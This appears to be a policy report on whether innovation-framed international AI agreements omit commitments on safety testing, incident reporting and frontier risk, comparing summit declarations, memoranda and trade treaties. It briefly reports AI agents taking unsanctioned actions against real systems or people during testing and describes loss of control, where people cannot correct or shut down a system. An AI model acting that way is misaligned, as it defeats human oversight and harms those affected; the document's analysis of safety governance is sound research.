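# Innovation framing and safety commitments in international AI agreements

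## How states cooperate on AI and how a text's framing can be measured

Governments set out how they plan to cooperate on artificial intelligence (AI) in international agreements, which include summit declarations, memoranda between ministries, technology partnerships, clauses in trade agreements and, so far, one binding treaty. Some of these texts present AI mainly as a source of growth, exports and national advantage, and others mainly as a source of danger. This raises the question of whether governments that cooperate for the sake of innovation leave out the testing of AI models, the reporting of accidents and the risks of the most capable systems. If they do, two further questions are whether the framing is the reason and whether it predicts the rules those governments later adopt at home.

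The emphasis in international AI talks shifted from safety to innovation within about fifteen months. At Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged that AI could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm". At the Paris summit in February 2025, US vice president JD Vance said he had come to discuss opportunity, not safety. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), a discourse analysis of AI executives, treats Paris as the point where the turn from safety to innovation became the consensus. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) interprets the summit similarly and notes that Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. This evidence covers only speeches and names. Finding out whether the clauses of agreements also changed takes some legal and conceptual groundwork.

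### Kinds of instrument and their legal force

An instrument is any text in which states record cooperation, binding or not. The strongest kind is the treaty, which the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines as a written agreement between states governed by international law. Foreign ministries and parliaments usually have a say in treaties. In Britain, the Foreign Secretary is responsible for concluding them even when another department leads the negotiation, according to *UK Treaties*, published by the foreign ministry (FCDO). Members of Parliament then have 21 days to object under Parliament's procedure.

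The only binding treaty devoted to AI is the Framework Convention, which the Council of Europe, the continent's human-rights organisation, opened for signature in September 2024. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, count eleven non-member states among its negotiators, five Latin American and none African. Nearly all other international texts on AI are non-binding. Digital Policy Alert's library of digital rules, *Explore Clairk's document collection*, lists eleven texts under international cooperation on AI, and the Convention is the only treaty among them.

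A memorandum of understanding (MOU) is a written arrangement between governments or agencies, usually without legal force. Drafters signal the lack of legal force through word choice. Australian officials who follow the foreign ministry (DFAT) document *Australia’s practice for concluding less-than-treaty status instruments* write "will" where a treaty would use "shall", and "participants" where it would use "parties". Hill (2024), in *‘Good’ or ‘bad’ practices on the types of provisions*, gives much the same advice based on British practice, but adds that some states also use the title MOU for binding texts.

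A text's label alone does not settle whether it is binding. The International Law Commission, the UN body of jurists that works on clarifying international law, has been drafting conclusions on this question. Fife (2026), in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*, explains that the drafters would look case by case for the participants' common intention, as the International Court of Justice did with a memorandum between Somalia and Kenya. An express statement that a text is not binding is "normally sufficient" to show that intention, though other clauses may contradict it. Non-binding texts can still carry moral and political weight, according to the US State Department's *Guidance on Non-Binding Documents*.

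The safety content of an agreement may depend more on which agency drafts it than on its legal force. In Australia, the agency that wants an MOU drafts and negotiates it, and the foreign ministry clears it mainly by checking that it contains no treaty language. That check does not cover whether the text should include a clause on testing AI models. A trade ministry and a science ministry could easily produce quite different memoranda on behalf of the same government.

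Technology partnerships are broader. Leaders sign a single text covering several technologies, and agencies fill in the detail. The US–UK Technology Prosperity Deal of 18 September 2025, set out in the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding*, covers AI, civil nuclear power, fusion and quantum technology. It creates no legal obligations and commits neither side to spend money. The same day, NTIA (2025), the US telecommunications agency, announced a further memorandum with a British department to carry it out. The two governments tied the partnership to progress on their Economic Prosperity Deal, a trade document of May 2025 that, despite its name, is expressly not legally binding in the version from the White House (2025). Standing dialogues are looser still, such as the India–US TRUST initiative of February 2025, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists alongside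 the EU–India Trade and Technology Council.

Summit declarations are the most visible instruments and among the weakest legally. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) classifies the outcomes of the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris summits as voluntary. In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) note that the series has had no formal structure and depends heavily on each host. They describe its scope widening from the safety of advanced AI at Bletchley to include the technology's opportunities at Seoul and subjects such as the future of work and culture at Paris. The signatories also changed, with China signing at Bletchley and Paris but not at Seoul (*From Turing to Tomorrow*, 2025). Companies made safety commitments at Seoul too, but these fall outside the definition of an instrument because states did not make them.

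Trade agreements reverse this pattern because they are binding texts in which many clauses impose little obligation. Trade ministries negotiate them, and the newest type, the digital economy agreement, is a trade treaty devoted to digital rules such as data flows, source code and AI cooperation. *TAPED Codebook* (Burri and Vásquez Callo-Müller, 2025), the guide to a dataset of digital clauses, counts 477 preferential trade agreements since 2000, of which 247 have provisions on e-commerce or digital trade and 149 have a dedicated chapter. It grades "shall" as a hard commitment and "shall endeavour" as a soft one, and it treats a cooperation clause as non-binding unless the parties spell out an obligation within a specific framework and time. One treaty can therefore contain both a soft promise to cooperate on AI and a hard source-code clause, which bars governments from demanding access to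 software source code as a condition of market access.

### What a frame is

The best-known definition of framing in communication research comes from Entman (1993), *Framing*. To frame something is to select some aspects of it and make them more salient in a text, so as to promote a particular definition of the problem, an account of its causes, a moral judgment or a remedy. Entman's example is the cold war frame in American news, which presented foreign civil wars as problems, blamed communist rebels, condemned them as atheistic aggressors and recommended support for the other side.

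To show how strongly emphasis can affect people's choices, Entman cites an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other offered a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. The certain option was chosen by 72 percent. When the researchers said instead that 400 people would die under the same option, 22 percent chose it.

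Entman observes that what a frame leaves out may guide an audience as much as what it includes, so a clause missing from an AI agreement deserves attention. He also cautions that finding a frame in a text does not show that it influenced anyone. This caution matters more for AI agreements than for news, because the officials who read a memorandum on AI generally know the subject and may have written the text themselves, whereas Kahneman and Tversky's subjects came to their problem unprepared.

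According to AURA Lab, critics complain that scholars have defined framing in so many ways that the term can cover everything and explain little. A narrow definition avoids this problem. Here, a text's frame is the purpose given for cooperating on AI in its title and statement of purpose. This definition deliberately leaves out the recommended remedy, which Entman counted as part of the frame. Testing and incident reporting are remedies, so if they helped to define the frame, the claim that innovation-framed texts leave them out would be close to true by definition.

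A text is innovation-framed if its stated purpose is growth, adoption, exports or technological leadership. It is safety-framed if it aims to understand or reduce harm from AI, and security-framed if it aims to protect against hostile use, cyberattack or strategic rivals. Safety and security overlap in practice. Britain's AI Safety Institute, for example, still tests advanced models after being renamed the AI Security Institute. Some texts have two frames, such as the Seoul Declaration for "safe, innovative and inclusive AI", which counts as both safety-framed and innovation-framed because choosing one adjective would distort it.

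Vocabulary is a poor guide to a text's framing. In the foreword to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review of the dangers of AI, a British minister writes about transforming economies and prosperity for all. A count of upbeat words would misclassify that foreword.

### The three safety commitments

A safety commitment is a stated undertaking on safety testing, incident reporting or frontier risk.

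Safety testing means examining a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour, before or after release. Much of this work falls to AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Schwab and colleagues set a useful minimum standard in their survey of national rules, counting a provision only if it directs an identified actor to measure or check something and specifies what. A duty to audit every year would not count if it didn't specify what the audit must examine.

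Incident reporting means telling a government or another state about harm or near-harm caused by an AI system. Schwab and colleagues take their threshold from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. It covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious violations of rights, and serious harm to property, communities or the environment. They leave out near misses. That threshold is probably too high for agreements between states. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute disclosed nineteen cases, across ten evaluation runs, in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people during testing. A regime that required reports only of death or irreversible damage could miss many such cases.

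Frontier risk is the danger of severe harm from the most capable AI models. Legislators have tried to identify such models by the amount of computation used to train them. California's SB 53 sets the threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> operations, while the EU presumes systemic risk above 10<sup>25</sup>. Diplomats tend to describe the danger instead. Schwab and colleagues single out two risks that only advanced general-purpose systems carry. One is loss of control, in which people cannot reliably correct or shut down a system. The other is CBRN uplift, which is significant help towards chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

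### The coding rule

A coder reads the frame only from the title and purpose clause, and the safety content only from the operative clauses, which set out what the participants will do. A coder who judged both from the whole text would be more likely to label it "innovation" if it lacked a testing clause, and the coding itself would then produce a correlation between framing and safety content. Summit declarations seldom have numbered articles, so the coder treats the opening passage on why the governments have met as the purpose clause, and the paragraphs on what they resolve to do as the operative clauses.

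Each of the three commitments then receives a score from zero to three. Zero means it is absent from the operative clauses. One means the participants mention the subject without promising anything. Two means they state an intention to cooperate, and three means they promise a specific action, with an identifiable actor and object. The examples below are invented.

| Commitment | 1: mentioned | 2: intention to cooperate | 3: specific action |
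|---|---|---|---|
| Safety testing | Participants recognise the value of testing | Two institutes intend to share test methods | Two institutes will test a defined class of models before release and exchange results |
| Incident reporting | Participants note that incidents occur | Governments intend to exchange information on incidents | Each government will notify the other of incidents above a set threshold within a fixed time |
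| Frontier risk | Participants acknowledge severe risks from advanced models | Governments intend to study those risks together | Governments will set a danger threshold and act when a model crosses it |

Legal force is recorded separately and does not affect the score, so a non-binding memorandum can score a three while a treaty clause under which the parties "shall endeavour to cooperate" scores a two. Work labelled "evaluations" or "metrology" counts as safety testing if it examines models for dangerous abilities or behaviour.

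The Technology Prosperity Deal shows why a text's framing and its safety content need to be measured separately. Its numbered purpose clause is so general that its innovation frame comes mostly from the title. Its operative part nonetheless includes a partnership between the British and American institutes, which counts as safety content regardless of the title. Under this rule, a text's framing does not determine its safety score.

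Governments do not publish everything they sign. Schwab and colleagues excluded defence and national security from their survey because researchers in those fields cannot tell an unpublished instrument from one that does not exist. Even ordinary memoranda can be hard to trace. The treaties section of Australia's foreign ministry, for example, keeps no collection of them and leaves the signed originals with the lead agency. A score of zero therefore requires the complete text, and if an annex is missing, the entry should be left blank.

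The scores also don't measure what states do in practice. Two institutes may test models together for years without a clause requiring it, and ministers may sign a clause that nobody carries out. Prominence isn't measured either. Entman criticised coders who tally statements without asking how salient each one is, and the same criticism applies here, because a testing clause at the end of a long list scores the same as one in the first paragraph. Frames are harder to code because, as Hill observes, drafters of non-binding texts often state their purposes in broad terms, so some frames will rest on little more than a title. The scores also only rank commitments. A three is stronger than a one but not necessarily three times as strong, so averages across a handful of texts mean little.

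### Timeline

Dates are those of adoption or signature, except for the World Trade Organization text, which is dated by its published version.

| Date | Instrument |
|---|---|
| 2018 | United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement |
| 2019 | US–Japan Digital Trade Agreement |
| 2020 | Digital Economy Partnership Agreement (Chile, New Zealand, Singapore) |
| 2020 | Australia–Singapore Digital Economy Agreement |
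| 2022 | UK–Singapore Digital Economy Agreement |
| 2022 | Korea–Singapore Digital Partnership Agreement |
| October 2023 | G7 Hiroshima Process guiding principles and code of conduct |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration |
| April 2024 | US–UK memorandum of understanding on AI safety |
| May 2024 | Seoul Declaration, Seoul Statement of Intent and Seoul Ministerial Statement |
| July 2024 | World Trade Organization Agreement on Electronic Commerce |
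| September 2024 | Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI |
| February 2025 | Paris Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI |
| February 2025 | India–US TRUST initiative |
| May 2025 | US–UK Economic Prosperity Deal |
| May 2025 | EU–Singapore Digital Trade Agreement |
| September 2025 | US–UK Technology Prosperity Deal |
| February 2026 | New Delhi AI Impact Summit declaration |

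## Three explanations for missing safety commitments

If a coder scores innovation-framed texts lower than safety-framed ones on testing, incident reporting and frontier risk, there are three main ways to explain the gap, and the scores alone can't show which is right. According to the displacement view, the innovation frame pushes safety out of the negotiation. According to the interests view, governments that want no safety duties choose innovation language, and would have avoided the duties under any title. According to the continuity view, officials carry on much of the safety work under other names or in other forums, while a growth agenda brings in governments that had been put off by talk of danger.

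Commentators seldom hold just one of these views. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* (2025), an essay for the British defence think tank RUSI, gives evidence for all three. The interests view takes its logic from scholarship on tariffs, missiles and currency controls, written long before governments negotiated over AI.

### The displacement view

The displacement view attributes missing safety commitments to how governments organise negotiations. When a leader announces a partnership for growth, the job tends to fall to an economy or trade ministry. Its officials invite their usual contacts, such as investors, exporters and cloud companies, but not the staff who test models. The guests shape the agenda, so a delegate who raises bioweapons in a session on data-centre finance is off topic. The negotiators then sign a text with no testing clause. Whoever drafts the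 next agreement starts from that text, so officials have to argue for adding a clause that they previously only had to defend.

This explanation doesn't require anyone to oppose safety. Its answer to the objection that governments simply do what they want is that a government rarely wants only one thing. In 2025, British ministers were courting AI investment while the country's institute continued to test models for dangerous abilities, and both were government policy. On this account, the framing determines which officials draft the agreement. Australian practice, in which the agency that wants a memorandum also drafts it, makes that plausible.

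The best evidence concerns who had access to the summit. When France hosted the summit series, it renamed the meeting the AI Action Summit and gave more attention to economic opportunity. According to Ó hÉigeartaigh, groups presenting on security threats and companies' safety frameworks had to hastily arrange their own sessions in hotels around Paris. Discussion of the new *International AI Safety Report* took place in a back room. He counts himself among the safety researchers disappointed by the summit, so he is hardly neutral, but the locations of the meetings are easy to check.

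Anda Bologa, writing for CEPA, a Washington think tank on European policy, argues that the Paris summit turned into a contest over who could pay for computing power, with the European Commission presenting its InvestAI plan and France announcing €109 billion. She expects the countries that can offer computing power, training programmes, financing or deployments for others to copy to shape the agenda of later summits. If she is right, displacement reinforces itself, because a summit that rewards large offers attracts delegations able to make them, and a testing institute has little to announce there.

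Bologa applies the same reasoning to the New Delhi summit of February 2026, where about ninety governments endorsed the final declaration. They agreed to shared repositories, playbooks and guiding principles, but accepted no firm expectations about testing, disclosure or liability. In her view, so many signed because they had to commit to so little.

Torchio (2025), in *The Paris Summit*, a commentary for the European Policy Centre, found no substantial safety commitments in the Paris statement, even though the finished *International AI Safety Report* was already out. Ignorance of the risks is therefore a poor explanation for the omission. The organisers had not formally excluded safety either, since two of the summit's five official themes were trust in AI and global governance. Torchio also doesn't think growth and safety must compete. She advises Europe to treat the growth narrative as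 an opportunity while continuing to enforce its own rules.

There is less evidence for the other steps. Neither Bologa nor Ó hÉigeartaigh identifies the ministries that drafted the texts. There is some evidence for precedent, since signatories in Paris only "noted" earlier voluntary safety commitments and signatories in New Delhi left out the word "safety". But the second text could resemble the first because drafters copied it or because governments still wanted the same thing.

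The order of events is a larger problem. France chose the new name, presumably because it wanted investment, and that motive could explain both the frame and the missing clauses. Ó hÉigeartaigh concedes that he and many colleagues underestimated how fast political priorities were changing, which suggests that the priorities changed before the frame did. Entman's caution about inferring influence from texts applies here, and *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* likewise makes no claims about the social effects of AI executives' language.

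### The interests view

On the interests view, a government's preferences determine an agreement's framing, rather than the framing shaping what the government commits to. A government first decides which duties it will accept. It then picks a forum and a title that suit the decision, and its negotiators remove any remaining language it doesn't want. It later passes domestic laws that reflect the same preferences, and an observer who sees light regulation follow an innovation-framed agreement wrongly concludes that the agreement influenced the laws. If the title were about safety instead, on this view, the government would either demand the same omissions or decline to sign.

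Accounts of the Paris summit offer some support for the view that governments had made up their minds beforehand, in which case the innovation framing had little effect. Ó hÉigeartaigh relays a report in the *Times* that American officials had set conditions on what the statement could mention, including on references to existential risk. In *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green attribute Britain's refusal to sign partly to a preference for lighter regulation that predated the summit.

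This reasoning has a longer history in the study of treaties. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) responded to scholars such as Abram and Antonia Chayes, who had found that states mostly keep their treaties and that punishment plays almost no part in this. The managerial school, as the article calls these scholars, blamed the remaining breaches on ambiguous texts, weak administrations and economic shocks, and recommended consultation and technical help. Downs and colleagues accepted the finding about compliance but disagreed with the lesson the managerial school drew from it.

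They illustrate the mistake with a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to rehearsal time have harmed the orchestras in her district. She attends fifteen concerts there and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, hears few playing errors in either place, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. She overlooks the choice of music. An orchestra that has lost 75 percent of its rehearsals plays easier pieces, such as Haydn instead of Mahler. States also choose which commitments to make, and they rarely spend years negotiating a treaty that they expect to break.

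Downs and colleagues use "depth of cooperation" to mean the extent to which a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Since nobody can observe what states would have done, Downs and colleagues suggest estimating it from the situation when the treaty was signed or from the trend beforehand.

A simple model of tariffs shows why deeper agreements need stronger enforcement. Two states would both gain from lower tariffs, but each gains more in the short run by keeping its own high while the other's fall. In the model, each tariff starts at 100 percent. As the agreed cut gets deeper, the gain from cheating grows faster than the benefit of mutual compliance, so deterring cheating takes a heavier punishment, in which both sides return to high tariffs for a longer time. Two periods of punishment are enough to protect a cut of 5 percent. If states discount the future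 at 5 percent a period, even permanent punishment can't sustain a cut deeper than about 37 percent. States that can't or won't punish each other will therefore agree only to shallow treaties, and will comply with them.

Many past agreements fit this explanation. The 1972 interim agreement on strategic arms froze American and Soviet land-based missile launchers at roughly the numbers already built or under construction, and its successor, SALT II, left room for 50 to 70 percent more nuclear weapons. Most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before states ratified the Montreal Protocol. When trade rules became much stricter in the 1990s, governments also gave the new World Trade Organization faster dispute panels and made its authorization of retaliation nearly automatic.

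Some cases fit this explanation badly. The START treaty cut strategic nuclear warheads by about 40 percent without provisions for enforcement. Downs and colleagues answer that the Soviet Union was collapsing, so its earlier behaviour is a poor guide to what it would have done without a treaty. That may be true, but it also shows how freely analysts can choose the baseline, and a critic could use the same freedom against the Montreal example.

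A clause-by-clause score measures how specific a promise is, but not its depth, meaning how much it requires a government to change. A precise promise earns the top score even if two institutes were already doing what it describes, while a vaguer, lower-scoring one may require a government with no institute to build an agency from nothing. Interpreting the scores therefore requires knowing what each government was doing before it signed. If the signatories of the safety-framed Bletchley declaration promised only what they had already planned, the declaration deserves no more credit for later testing than an innovation-framed text deserves blame for a lack of testing.

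### The dispute over Article VIII

Political scientists have come closest to separating influence from selection in a study of Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty. Members that accept the article must not restrict current payments, such as those for imports and interest. Members choose whether and when to accept it, and many have waited decades under transitional rules that have no deadline. Once a member accepts, it cannot withdraw its acceptance. Researchers can thus compare members that have accepted the obligation with members that haven't.

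Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, used annual data on 133 members of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), averaging about twenty years each, to estimate the probability that a state would restrict payments in a given year. She held constant economic growth, reserves, the balance of payments, swings in the terms of trade, IMF borrowing and the time since the state's last restriction. The estimated probability was 0.87 for a state that had not signed up to Article VIII and 0.69 for an otherwise identical signatory. The difference peaked at about 27 percentage points two years after a state had lifted its restrictions and had nearly disappeared by the sixth year.

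Simmons attributes the effect to reputation. A government that accepts the duty tells investors what to expect, so breaking it damages its reputation more than abandoning an ordinary policy would. For every ten-point rise in the share of a region's members that had accepted Article VIII, the rate of acceptance among the rest also rose by about 31 percent. That result gives some support to the idea that precedents spread between AI agreements, although neighbours may also respond similarly to pressures that the model left out.

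Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, reanalysed the same data, starting with the years before signature. Among states that eventually accepted Article VIII, the share with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 percent over roughly the four years before they did so. By then their behaviour was statistically indistinguishable from that of states that had already signed. This is partly because the Fund's staff usually urged a member to accept the duty only after it had removed most of its restrictions.

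Some causes of signing, such as a government's sincere belief in open markets, don't appear in any dataset. Von Stein dealt with them by estimating three equations together:

- propensity to sign = θ + *w*γ + μ
- a signatory's propensity to restrict = α<sub>S</sub> + *x*<sub>S</sub>β<sub>S</sub> + ε<sub>S</sub>
- a non-signatory's propensity to restrict = α<sub>N</sub> + *x*<sub>N</sub>β<sub>N</sub> + ε<sub>N</sub>

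Here *w* and *x* stand for measured conditions such as growth and reserves, γ and β for the weight of each, and θ and α for baseline tendencies. μ and ε represent everything unmeasured. If belief in open markets makes a state both more likely to sign and less likely to restrict, μ and ε are negatively correlated. An ordinary regression then attributes the belief's effect to the treaty. Von Stein estimated the correlation at −0.53 for signatories, a highly significant result, and at −0.34 for non-signatories, which could be due to chance.

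With that correction, accepting Article VIII lowered the probability of restrictions by 13 percentage points in the first year after a state had liberalised and by almost nothing after that. Von Stein concludes that the treaty worked mainly as a screen, because signing took enough effort to put off governments that didn't mean to comply. Signing therefore showed which governments intended to comply more than it changed what they did. She still credits the Fund with encouraging the reforms that made members ready to sign.

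Simmons and Hopkins (2005) reply in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* that a treaty can both screen and constrain. If breaking a treaty damages a government's reputation, only governments that expect to comply will sign, so a treaty that constrains should also screen. Good behaviour before signing might also be an effect of the treaty, because a careful government makes sure it can comply before it signs.

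Simmons and Hopkins also dispute the statistics. Von Stein's model included a variable marking the years after signature, which predicted signatory status so perfectly that the estimates could not converge on correct values. When Simmons and Hopkins removed only the correction for selection from her model, the estimated effect rose from 9.8 to just 13.7 points for states that had restricted payments in the previous year. Most of the gap between the two studies therefore came from other choices, mainly how each accounted for time.

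They instead matched similar countries. They divided the data into six-year windows, found 66 in which a country accepted Article VIII in the fifth year, and looked for near-identical windows in which a country did not. They used openness to capital flows, membership of the world trade system and democracy as proxies for political will. They found matches for 42 to 47 of the 66 windows. In the year after signature, signatories were 24.2 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions (95 percent confidence interval 3.9 to 43.1).

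That interval is wide, and matching cannot correct for factors the researchers did not measure, which was von Stein's original objection. Both sides agree that states do not sign at random and find some effect soon after liberalisation, but they disagree about how large it is and how long it lasts. Neither study supports the strict claim that international commitments only ever mirror existing interests.

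These results need care when applied to AI, because none of these scholars compared the same duty under two different titles. They studied whether signing matters, whereas the displacement view is about what governments sign. The Fund's staff also held members back from accepting Article VIII until they were ready. Nobody vets the signatories of an AI declaration, and governments give up little by endorsing most such texts, so a signature on one reveals far less about a government than accepting Article VIII did.

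Screening also means that a text can predict behaviour well without causing it. Von Stein's eventual signatories already restricted payments less than the states that never signed, even long before they accepted the duty, so a forecaster could have predicted restrictions fairly well from the list of signatories. An innovation frame might likewise predict light domestic regulation without causing it, in which case rewriting the frame would not change the regulation.

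The purest version of the interests view does not easily explain one episode. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, an essay collection from the think tank Carnegie India, describe a "Bletchley effect" in which Britain, the United States, Singapore and the EU set up AI safety institutes after the 2023 summit. Governments may have planned some of these bodies already, and Downs and colleagues' argument gives a reason to check. Still, several governments creating the same kind of agency so soon after a safety-framed summit is at least what one would expect if frames had some influence of their own.

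### The continuity view

According to the continuity view, the safety clauses may not really be missing. In one version of this view, officials who still want to examine models for dangerous abilities call the work measurement, standards or security because "safety" has become an awkward word in some governments. The staff, methods and partner companies may hardly change.

Singh and colleagues trace this relabelling across the summits, from the existential risks of Bletchley to "secure and trusted AI" in New Delhi. Their main example is the AI Safety Commons, which the New Delhi summit's working group on safe and trusted AI proposed even though the leaders left the word "safety" out of their declaration. The Commons would be a shared global repository to help countries in the Global South test, evaluate and deploy AI systems. Singh and colleagues present it as a sign that India remained committed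 to safety discussions, although it had not pressed for the word in the declaration. The existing institutes now give more attention to national-security risks such as cyberattacks and biological threats, both of which fall within frontier risk.

Relabelling can also hide a loss of safety content. In New Delhi, thirteen AI companies promised to strengthen the evaluation of their models in underrepresented languages and cultures. These tests are useful, but they mainly measure whether a model works well for Tamil or Swahili speakers, so a coder looking for tests of dangerous abilities would not count them. The continuity view is correct only if the old content survives under the new label, and the only way to check is to read what the testers have agreed to look for.

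Ó hÉigeartaigh reaches a related position, although he criticised the Paris summit. He advises against steering the next summit back to Bletchley's goals, because he thinks a single meeting on growth, extreme risk and social harms would set their advocates against each other and produce watered-down texts. He prefers separate channels for the most advanced models, starting with the British and American institutes and later bringing in allies. He expects the US government to accept a narrow security agenda more easily than broad regulation. If governments took this advice, an innovation-framed text without safety clauses would be evidence of a division of labour, provided that the other channel existed and had safety clauses of its own.

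Another version of the continuity view is about who takes part. A government with few AI companies and little computing power has limited reason to send ministers to a discussion of models built in California. It has more reason if the talks also cover access to computing power, tools that work in local languages, and help with hospitals or schools. Once it joins, it gains a say in what the rules cover and can acquire the skills to test the systems it buys. Singh and colleagues argue that development and access for the poorest users are legitimate organising principles for global cooperation, and that governments need not settle questions of safety first.

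They support this with an argument about capacity. Evaluating advanced models is expensive, and mostly only large technology companies and state-backed institutes can do it. The collection therefore suggests that Switzerland, which will host the 2027 summit, explore an international body modelled on CERN, the shared European physics laboratory, to audit models independently for countries that cannot do so themselves. By this argument, an agreement to share computing power and skills may do more for safety testing than a testing clause that most signatories could not carry out.

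A growth agenda may even produce something close to incident reporting. The New Delhi summit created the Global AI Impact Commons, a repository of successful AI projects for other countries to copy. One entry is Adalat AI, a system used in Indian courtrooms that African countries with a similar common-law tradition are now trying out. Singh and colleagues propose adding "failure stories", including projects that caused unintended harm to users. A public archive of failures would not require governments to notify each other, but it would collect some of the information that incident reporting would, and governments may be more willing to contribute if they see it as help with procurement.

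Some supporters of a broader agenda go further and welcome the change of subject. Tasioulas and colleagues approved of the Paris summit's move from safety rhetoric centred on existential threats to sustainability, human rights, inclusion and the future of work. They take seriously JD Vance's argument that large companies may ask for safety rules to keep out smaller competitors. But they want stronger antitrust enforcement and labour protection rather than less regulation, and they call the summit a missed opportunity because the leading democracies failed to agree on a common approach.

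A commentary published by eTrade for all, a digital-trade partnership led by the UN's trade and development body, treats the Paris summit as a success because delegates turned from speculative long-term dangers to jobs, consumer protection and the concentration of market power. It also praises the summit statement's support for national ownership of AI strategies and for the United Nations.

Much of what these authors value lies outside the three safety commitments. Protecting workers from replacement is a serious aim, but doing so won't show whether a model can help someone make a pathogen. To that extent they dispute the purpose of AI agreements, and a missing frontier-risk clause would not trouble them. Their case also depends on governments actually discussing present harms, and Ó hÉigeartaigh found that those discussions were notably muted in Paris too.

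The claim about participation also has a factual weakness. China and India both signed at Bletchley, so a safety agenda did not keep every large developing country away. Hosts also decide how many governments to invite, so a longer list of signatories may reflect more invitations. Bologa takes the ninety or so endorsements in New Delhi as a sign of how little the text demanded, while Singh and colleagues take them as proof that a Global South country can set terms that others accept. What the newer signatories do next should help decide between these readings. If they help build the AI Safety Commons, train evaluators, join testing networks or do anything similar, the growth agenda will have widened safety work, but otherwise Bologa's reading is the better one.

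### What each view predicts

All three explanations are compatible with innovation-framed texts that have few safety clauses, so counting missing clauses again will not distinguish them. Comparing two texts that the same government signed within a few months, one about growth and one about safety, is more useful. The government's interests are roughly the same both times, so a difference between the texts is evidence for displacement, unless the government planned from the start to divide the subjects between them. Successive drafts of one text can show whether a safety clause was never proposed or whether a particular government removed it. For domestic law, the test is whether knowing the text improves a forecast of the government's laws based on what it was already doing.

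Different explanations can also apply to different agreements, or to different stages of the same one. For example, an official may choose a title about growth because ministers dislike safety duties, and the title may then keep out a testing clause that those ministers would not have objected to.

| View | Texts | Negotiations | Later domestic law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement | The same government accepts safety clauses in safety-framed texts and omits them from innovation-framed ones; omissions carry over into later texts | Economic ministries lead, testers are absent, and safety clauses are never proposed or lapse without an objection | Rules turn out weaker than the government's earlier policy would suggest, and the change follows signature |
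| Interests | Safety content follows each government's existing policy whatever the title; clauses that do appear require little new action | Governments arrive with fixed positions and strike out unwelcome clauses, or refuse to sign | Rules match positions that predate the text, and change when governments or their interests change |
| Continuity | Testing appears as standards, measurement or security, or in a parallel agreement; access and capacity clauses bring in more signatories | Safety officials move to technical or security channels; new participants ask for skills and computing power | Testing continues under other names, and new signatories begin to build the capacity for it |

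## What the summit declarations say

The AI summits are a good place to start comparing texts because they produced five in 27 months, and many governments signed both the earliest and the latest. The British hosts at Bletchley in November 2023 wanted to discuss safety, while the Indian hosts in New Delhi in February 2026 wanted to discuss how to spread the benefits of AI. Their declarations differ the most of the five, so they serve as a worked example of the coding rule.

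### Bletchley and New Delhi side by side

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) opens with AI's "enormous global opportunities", and its signatories welcome earlier cooperation to promote growth and innovation. But the text is safety-framed, because the signatories affirm that people will enjoy these benefits only if companies and governments develop and use AI "in a manner that is safe".

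India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published the New Delhi declaration with its list of endorsers. The declaration opens with the idea that AI fulfils its promise only when all of humanity shares the benefits. The endorsers organise their cooperation under seven pillars, which include skills, scientific research, energy efficiency and economic growth. Only the pillar on trustworthy systems deals directly with harm. The declaration is innovation-framed because its main purpose is wider adoption of AI, although its drafters seem to have cared more about development in poorer countries than about technological leadership.

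On safety testing, the Bletchley signatories affirmed that companies building frontier AI have "a particularly strong responsibility" for its safety, including through tests. That passage alone would score a one because it describes what companies should do, not governments. The declaration scores a two because its closing agenda has governments building risk-based policies in their own countries, "collaborating as appropriate". Those policies include "tools for safety testing" and more expertise in the public sector. This is a weak two, and a stricter coder could give it a one.

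Singh and colleagues report that countries and companies at the Bletchley summit agreed to state-led testing of new models before deployment. The summit's declaration contains no such agreement, but a separate chair's statement from Bletchley covers safety testing, and the leaders who met in Seoul six months later acknowledged it. Scoring only the declaration therefore understates what governments agreed about testing at the summit.

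The New Delhi endorsers covered testing under "Secure and Trusted AI". They recognised the Trusted AI Commons, a voluntary platform that collects "tools, benchmarks and best practices" for anyone to adapt. A benchmark is a standard test of a model, but the endorsers did not specify what these benchmarks should measure. They also mentioned security and "industry-led voluntary measures". The score is one, but it would be zero if a coder required an explicit reference to dangerous behaviour. The platform is probably the AI Safety Commons that the summit's working group had proposed, which would give some support to the continuity view.

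Neither declaration has a clause on incident reporting, so both score zero. The Bletchley signatories encouraged companies to be open about their plans to "measure, monitor and mitigate potentially harmful capabilities", but that refers to what a model could do, not to incidents that have already happened.

The difference is widest on frontier risk. The Bletchley warning of "catastrophic" harm, which commentators quote most often, would score only one on its own because it describes a danger but contains no commitment. The declaration scores two because the signatories also resolved to strengthen their cooperation to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on the risks of frontier AI. They also agreed to support an international network of scientific research. The New Delhi endorsers called a deeper understanding of "potential security aspects" important. That phrase could refer to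 anything from stolen passwords to biological weapons, and the text never mentions the most capable models, so it scores zero.

| | Bletchley, 2023 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
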